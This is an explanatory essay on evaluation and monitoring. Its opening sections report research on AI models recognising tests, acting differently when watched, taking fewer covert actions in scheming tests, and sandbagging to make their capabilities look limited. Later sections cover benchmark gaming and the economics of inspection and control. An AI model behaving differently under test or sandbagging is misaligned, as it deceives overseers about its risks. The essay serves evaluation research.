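Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. In 2025, Needham and co-authors did this with nine leading models, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI agent used tools. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

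*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. All three have since released newer models, so the best scores are probably higher now.

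These scores depend partly on how researchers obtain them. Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08 compared with using questions chosen to suit that model. The scores also depended on which model had written the replies in the real conversations. Replies by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use to every model that judged them. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

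Even an accurate score of this kind would not show whether more tests would catch a misaligned AI. The score measures how well an AI separates tests from real use on average, but in Chen and colleagues' model the outcome depends on how often real use contains something that never appears in a test. An AI that scores 0.6 could still find this proof of real use in a few tasks. If a misaligned AI scored 0.9 using only inconclusive hints, enough tests would eventually catch it.

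Simple changes to a test's appearance may not stop the strongest models from recognising it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context.

Some models state, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model did so rose from 20% to 80% during training. But the absence of such a statement is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a signal inside each of six open-weight models that separated tests from real conversations, with scores above 0.7. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers to 1,000 test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal barely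 predicted which answers did show it.

A model's statements can still undermine a test. Heidari and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, so to measure the effect of recognition, researchers have to change the model's awareness while keeping the test the same. Hua and co-authors (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in real use. When they suppressed its internal signal for being in a test, it wrote as if in real use, even when the prompt contained clues that it was being tested. This shows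 that researchers can sometimes undo the effect of recognition, although they had trained this model to react to tests.

*Xeno-Interpretability* describes similar evidence from safety tests for scheming, which means a model secretly working against its users or developers. Models that reasoned explicitly about being in a test took fewer covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Good results on such tests may therefore be partly due to models recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless the claim specifies which aspect of awareness was measured.

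*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the models may be trying to please their testers, so none of this proves that they have a plan. Models given extra training in sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, became better at detecting clues that they were being tested. In one open model, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening those linked to scheming. A sycophantic model might also misbehave in a test because it detects that the researchers hope to catch it misbehaving, and the test would then overstate the danger.

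Evolution can produce the same pattern without any intention. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment in which a researcher tested self-copying computer programs at particular times to try to weed out the fastest copiers. The programs evolved to copy themselves slowly during the tests and quickly the rest of the time.

The objection is right about motives, but if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, the tests are misleading whatever the cause. The cause matters more once an evaluator removes the clue that the model relies on. A strategic model may look for another clue, while a model with a fixed habit will probably behave in the test as it does in real use.

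### What present tests can support

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, weighed this kind of evidence in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It did not think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment.

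An argument from limited ability also depends on tests. Kovařík and colleagues point out that even a test an AI recognises can show a minimum level of ability, because the AI can't demonstrate a skill it lacks. But the argument requires an upper limit, and an AI can make that limit look too low by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). A model's failures in everyday work, where its training has pushed it to do well, are therefore better evidence of its limits than a poor score on a test of dangerous skills.

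Monitoring AI systems in use can make up for some weaknesses of tests, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Developers who train for the benchmark

A developer can game a test even if its AI system can't detect that it is being tested. A high place on a public leaderboard attracts customers and investors, so developers have reason to train for whatever it measures. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an evaluator who knows how to test only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the developer knows which kinds of task count, it can neglect the rest, even without seeing the questions in advance.

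Suppose eight skills matter equally, and the evaluator has tests for four of them. The developer has 100 days for training, and the model's score on each skill is ten times the square root of the days spent on it. If the evaluator publishes the list, the developer spends 25 days on each of the four skills. The model scores 50 on those and 0 on the others, an average of 25. If the evaluator instead picks one test in secret, and the developer thinks any of the eight skills could come up, it spends 12.5 days on each. The model then scores about 35 on each.

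Truong and colleagues prove that when an evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result. Choosing the tasks secretly and at random encourages broader training, but only while the developer believes that the evaluator might be able to test more than she actually can. A developer that knew the evaluator had tests for only four skills would train for just those four. The model also assumes that secrecy doesn't make the developer work less, whereas Lazear's slower pupils gave up when the exam could cover anything.

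Test tasks become less secret as a leaderboard publishes new results. Truong and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting harm that grows with kt / (kt + F), where k is the number of tasks revealed per round, t the number of rounds and F the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks, revealing ten per round raises this fraction to 9% after four rounds and 50% after 40. Revealing one per round raises it to only 9% after 40 rounds.

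But a score based on one task depends largely on which task was chosen. If a model's scores on different tasks typically vary by 20 points around its average, a single-task result will typically be off by about 20 points, and an average over 16 tasks by about 5. An evaluator who wants stable rankings therefore has to reveal more tasks.

The evaluator can partly escape this trade-off by adding tasks in areas where users report failures that the tests missed. The developer's knowledge then goes out of date, and the benchmark better reflects what society needs. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on real benchmark data. The evaluator's tests at first covered only four of eight skills. The harm from specialised training kept growing without new tasks, but peaked and then declined when the evaluator added them. Faster updates allowed the evaluator to reveal more tasks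 per round without increasing this harm. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do now.

The developer in the simulation was a formula, so these results don't show how quickly real companies would learn to exploit a private benchmark. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work. Frequent updates may also be hard. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

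## When the option to check does harm

A check that nobody can recognise or fake can still leave the evaluator worse off than having no way to check. Other people respond to what they expect her to do with the information, and she may not be able to convince them that she won't use it.

### A partner who can guess the password

In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice proposes a start-up to Bob. If he accepts, it succeeds and earns each of them 100. Bob then puts his profit in a savings account with a four-letter password, and Alice can either leave the account alone or try to guess the password once. If she guesses right, she ends up with 200 and Bob with −10, because he could have spent his time on something else. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, which is worth −999 to her, and Bob gets 123, including 23 for the pleasure of seeing her caught.

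If Bob picks one of the 456,976 possible passwords at random, Alice has almost no chance of guessing it, so she leaves the account alone. Bob can safely accept, and each of them gets 100.

Now suppose that Bob uses a program to pick the password, and that Alice can pay to simulate the program once the money is in the account. Stealing would earn her an extra 100, so she would pay any price below that to simulate. Bob foresees this and turns the project down, so both get nothing. Although Alice never simulates the program, she ends up 100 worse off than if she couldn't.

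Simulation protected Alice in the story of Alice and Bobble, but here Bob needs protection from Alice, and he has it only as long as she can't predict what he will do. A weaker kind of simulation that showed Alice only the probability of each password would be harmless, because all the passwords are equally likely. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, where cooperation depends on privacy, simulation that reveals only the probabilities is better for society than simulation that reveals the exact choice. In the loan example, by contrast, randomness that Alice couldn't predict ruined the deal.

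Sometimes both players do best when it takes a moderate amount of effort for one to simulate the other. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which a deal could benefit both players, but is unfair to the simulator if she never simulates and unfair to the other player if she always does. Either can walk away, so both benefit only when simulation takes enough effort that she doesn't always do it, but not so much that she never does.

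### When a rival wants to be seen

Kovařík and colleagues also describe a commitment game in which simulation hurts the simulator, even though it is free and voluntary. The payoffs could describe two firms that share a market. Bob's firm either holds back or expands, and Alice's either stands firm or gives way. Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob holds back | Bob expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stands firm** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
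| **Alice gives way** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

If neither can see the other's choice, Bob does better by holding back, whatever Alice does. She therefore stands firm and gets 2, while he gets 1. If she can see his choice before she acts, he expands, because her best reply to that is to give way, and he gets 2 while she gets 1.

Suppose Alice can look for free and Bob expects her to. He expands, and she then can't do better by not looking, because standing firm would give her 0. The old equilibrium, in which she stands firm without looking, still exists but is fragile, because looking is never worse for her than standing firm and is better if Bob expands by mistake. If someone paid her to look, she would always look, and the old equilibrium would disappear.

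A small penalty for looking doesn't solve the problem. If looking reduces her payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which she looks half the time and otherwise gives way, while Bob expands 95% of the time. Her average payoff is then 0.95, compared with 2 in the old equilibrium.

Huck and Müller's market experiment had much the same structure, but it tested whether the leader could profit from having its move seen. The follower would have preferred not to see it. To gain from not seeing Bob's plans, Alice has to make it impossible for herself to look, for example by cutting off her access to them, and Bob has to know that she has done it. If she only decides in private not to look, he will still expand.

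### Knowing too much to carry out a threat

An employer who threatens to dismiss anyone who fails may find it harder to follow through if she knows why they failed. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) shows that cheaper information about a worker's performance can weaken the worker's incentives by making it harder for the employer to commit to such threats.

Suppose half of all workers are able and half are less able, and neither they nor the employer can tell who is which. An able worker succeeds 90% of the time with effort and 50% without it. A less able worker succeeds 50% of the time with effort and 10% without it. Making an effort lowers a worker's payoff by 10, and keeping the job for a second and final year raises it by 50. Nobody makes an effort in the final year, because there is no job left to lose.

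If the employer sees only results, she dismisses everyone who fails in the first year, because only one in six of them is able, compared with half of the replacements. Effort raises a worker's chance of staying by 40 percentage points, which is worth 20 to him, so he makes the effort.

Now suppose she learns from a free and accurate test at the end of the first year which workers are able. She keeps an able worker even if he failed, because a replacement has only an even chance of being able, and she dismisses a less able one even if he succeeded. Effort no longer affects who stays, so no one makes an effort.

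| What the employer learns about 100 workers | Successes in year one | Successes in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their results | 70 | 34 | 104 |
| Their results and their ability | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The second year goes better because the test helps her choose staff, but she loses far more in the first year than she gains in the second. Promising to ignore the test would not help her, because at the end of the first year she would gain by breaking the promise.

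The employer in the example could keep her distance instead. A company usually knows less about why a delivery is late when the parts come from an independent supplier than when they come from its own workshop, so it finds it easier to drop the supplier. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, find that a firm's owner and manager may both want to restrict what the owner can monitor if they can renegotiate their contract later. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, shows that cutting the flow of information between the two sides can also strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what he knows. If success is easy to verify, the employer could more simply offer a bonus of a little over 25 for success, which would make effort worthwhile even with the test.

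### Watching the decision instead of the result

An employer wants an expert to use his own judgement, but an expert who cares about his reputation may instead do what the employer expects a good expert to do. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that this can happen when the employer sees the expert's decision as well as its result.

One of Prat's examples can be applied to an investor and a fund manager. Each year either a bold or a cautious strategy is right, with equal probability. The manager is equally likely to be good or bad, and doesn't know which he is. A good manager always recognises a year that calls for boldness, but in other years his impression is no better than a coin toss, and a bad manager's impression is no better than that in any year. The manager wants the investor to think he is good.

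If the investor sees only whether the decision was right, the manager does best to follow his impression. He is then right five times in eight, and a right decision raises the investor's estimate that the manager is good from 50% to 60%.

If she also sees which strategy he chose, she can draw finer conclusions. The table shows her estimate of the chance that he is good, assuming he follows his impression.

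| | Decision turns out right | Decision turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold strategy** | 67% | 50% |
| **Cautious strategy** | 50% | 0% |

A good manager never misses a year that calls for boldness, so a cautious decision that turns out wrong proves that the manager is bad. A bold decision is therefore better for his reputation whether or not it is right, and a manager whose impression favours caution will ignore that impression. In equilibrium, his choice does not depend on his impression, so he is right only half the time and the investor learns nothing about his ability.

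The damage depends on how uneven the expert's skill is. If good managers also recognised at least 75% of the years that call for caution, a cautious decision would hurt the manager's reputation less, and the fear of being wrong would be enough for him to follow his impression. The investor could then watch his decisions without doing harm, and would learn more about him. But as Prat points out, the investor should most want to commit to not seeing the decision in the cases where seeing it afterwards would teach her the most.

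The investor in the example would have to commit to never seeing the strategy, because seeing it after the result would tell her just as much. When an expert's skill is less lopsided, keeping the decision secret until its results are known can be enough. The fear of being wrong then gives him a reason to follow his impression. If people judge him before the results come in, he can conform without that risk. Prat notes that more than 30 countries have open-government codes, all of which allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. In Sweden, citizens have no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out. Prat also cites a 1992 study of American funds by Josef Lakonishok and co-authors, in which pension funds did worse than mutual funds even though professionals watched the pension funds' strategies more closely. This fits the theory, but the two kinds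 of fund differ in other ways too.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that seeing the results can also hurt the employer when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and missing it would be 20 times as bad as treating a healthy person. The patient should have the treatment. But a doctor who wants a record of correct diagnoses will send the patient home, because that will be the correct diagnosis nine times out of ten.

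### Inspections that reveal military secrets

In 2016, the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, about 2.2% of everything it produced. Rival countries could often keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons if they agreed on limits and each could be sure that the other was complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they seldom make such agreements. Countries fear secret cheating, and letting inspectors in could ease that fear, but inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

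Coe and Vaynman model a country that might arm in secret and a rival that might monitor it. In each short period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then knows about it. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. Arming costs k per period, and success is worth G more to the country than having no deal. The rival rewards compliance with concessions worth R, which stop when it discovers cheating. If we ignore discounting over one short period, the country complies when

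(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × R ≥ λG − k.

Suppose λ is 10%, G is 100 and k is 2, so the right-hand side is 8, and a deal would save the two countries a total of 20 compared with an arms race. The more reliably the rival detects cheating, the smaller the reward it has to offer and the more it can keep for itself.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection, τ | Reward needed, R | What the rival keeps out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
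| Satellites only | 10% | 42 | No deal possible |
| Visits to declared bases | 50% | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| Visits to any site | 90% | 8.8 | 11.2 |

The rival must also prefer the deal to exploiting what its inspectors have learned. The deal is worth 5.5 to the rival, so it keeps the deal if visits to declared bases would improve its prospects in a war by 4. If those visits would improve its prospects by 10, and visits to any site by 30, no level of monitoring works, because either kind of visit would tempt the rival to attack and satellites alone reveal too little to stop the other side from cheating.

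Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq, which they argue had nothing to hide, obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspections could never convince the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which each country could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside, but the two accepted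 inspections in the rare cases where they expected them to reveal little else.

The evidence comes from historical records, which make it hard to isolate one cause. Some scholars put more weight on domestic politics, since hawks on each side often refused to trust the other side. Coe and Vaynman reply that strict enough monitoring would have satisfied the hawks, but it was too dangerous to allow. According to a summary by New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that domestic politics can also make arms control possible, through the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest.

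Technology can reduce what inspectors learn. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. The inspected country preloads detectors with the reverse of the image that a genuine warhead would produce, so inspectors see a blank if the warhead is genuine. The method only checks warheads that the country presents, so it can't find hidden ones.

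### Committing not to look

The factory's inspector needed a way to commit to visits that she would later want to skip. In the cases above, the evaluator has the opposite problem, because the others know that once they have acted, she will want to look or to use what she has seen.

| Case | What the evaluator would do with the information | What would prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Steal the partner's money | Let her learn only the odds |
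| Shared market | Give way to a rival that expands | Cut off her access and let the rival know |
| Threat of dismissal | Keep able workers who failed | Keep a distance, or pay for results |
| Fund manager | Judge the manager by his choice of strategy | Show her only the result, never the choice |
| Arms agreement | Plan an attack | Use tests that answer only the agreed question |

A promise not to check is seldom enough, because an inspector can publish a receipt for a visit but has no similar way to prove that she stayed away. Most of the remedies therefore keep the information from reaching her at all.

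### Workers who give less when controlled

The people in these examples care only about their payoffs, but real people may also resent a check. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment that tested this. One person, the agent, had 120 points, and another, the principal, had none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received two for each. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave him free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group. Each agent said how much he would give in each case, and the principal's decision then determined which answer counted.

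A selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose it.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift if left free | Average gift if controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. A minimum of 5 or 10 therefore reduced the principal's income, while a minimum of 20 raised it. Most principals seem to have anticipated this, since only a little over a quarter imposed the minimum when it was 5 or 10, compared with about half when it was 20.

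A minimum forces selfish agents to give more but leads generous ones to give less. Suppose that, without a minimum, three agents in ten would give nothing and the other seven would give 30, for an average of 21. If a minimum of 10 leads the generous agents to cut their gifts to 20, the average falls to 17. But if six of the ten are selfish, the same minimum raises the average from 12 to 14. Whether a minimum raises the average gift therefore depends on the share of generous agents, even if they all resent control equally.

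This may be one reason why later results differ. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, ran four replications of the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 subjects in total. They again found that some agents gave less under control, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The hidden cost therefore seems real, but its size varies a lot between groups of people.

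A minimum also differs from an inspection, since it restricts the agent's choices without letting the principal observe them. David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval (2008) studied monitoring itself in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, with agents who worked on a real task. Most agents worked harder when the principal monitored them more, as the standard theory predicts, but above a certain level more monitoring reduced effort. This reversal depended on whether the principal and agent had a personal connection and whether the agent's output affected the principal's earnings.

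### The call-centre experiment

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, ran a field experiment at a company that raised money for charities by telephone. Employees earned more if they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company called back a sample of the supposed donors and told employees which pledges were false. During the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it reported back at different sites, so that monitoring appeared to become looser or tighter. It kept checking throughout, so the researchers could measure how much employees actually cheated.

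When monitoring appeared to loosen, a significant share of employees cheated more, while many others did not change their behaviour. Those who cheated more tended to think that the company treated its staff unfairly or didn't care about them. A firm that stopped checking to show trust would therefore have lost money on some employees and gained little from those who were honest anyway.

This experiment shows that routine monitoring can deter cheating, but it doesn't show how staff would react to a new check aimed at them personally. The company had always made these calls, and employees noticed only that it caught more or fewer false pledges. No manager told a particular employee that she had decided to control him. The result therefore conflicts less directly with Kosfeld and Falk's findings than it may seem to.

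### Why people might resent a check

Researchers have suggested several reasons why control might reduce effort. They lead to different expectations about when it will do so.

| Explanation | Why effort falls | When the effect should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The check signals distrust | The agent learns that the principal has a low opinion of him | When the principal did not choose the check |
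| Loss of intrinsic motivation | The work feels less like the agent's own choice | When the agent had no interest in the work to begin with |
| Reciprocity | The agent repays an unfriendly act | When the principal did not choose the check, or lower effort costs her nothing |

Most agents who reacted badly in Kosfeld and Falk's experiment said that they saw control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Such explanations are not always reliable, but another part of the experiment helps to separate distrust from the loss of freedom. Agents gave considerably more when the rules imposed a minimum of 10 than when a principal chose to impose the same minimum. Both groups had equally little freedom, so the difference suggests that it mattered that a person had chosen the restriction. The agents also had no task to lose interest in, though some may have enjoyed being generous.

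That result is consistent with both distrust and reciprocity. Dickinson and Villeval's findings give some support to reciprocity, because an agent can punish a principal by working less only if she depends on his output. A loss of interest in the task should have reduced effort even when the principal didn't depend on his output. But an agent may also care more about a principal's opinion when they have met or when his work affects her, so these experiments don't rule out distrust as a separate cause.

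Monitoring can also reduce effort through incentives alone. *More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996) shows that this can happen when pay drops sharply once observed shirking passes a critical level. Suppose a worker loses his job if his employer measures more than 60 minutes of idling a day, and her measurement can be off by up to 20 minutes either way. If he values the job highly, he idles for only 40 minutes to be safe. If she buys an accurate clock, he can safely idle for 60. An experimenter who saw only the drop in effort might wrongly conclude that the worker resented the clock.

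A party with no pride and no enjoyment of its work, such as a simple trading program, cannot lose intrinsic motivation or want to retaliate. It can still respond to distrust, because a check may reveal what the checker expects and therefore what the checker is likely to do. For example, the two traders earn 3 each from honest trade. Their relationship lasts 2.5 months on average, and cheating is always discovered. Honesty is worthwhile for one trader only if he thinks the chance that the other will start cheating this month is at most 50%.

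Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that his partner will cheat, and then learns that she has begun to open every crate he sends. She apparently expects him to cheat, and a trader who expects to be cheated does best to cheat first. If this raises his estimate to 60%, he cheats too, even though he doesn't resent being checked. If an industry rule had required every buyer to open every crate, he would have learned nothing about her intentions and would have kept sending sound goods.
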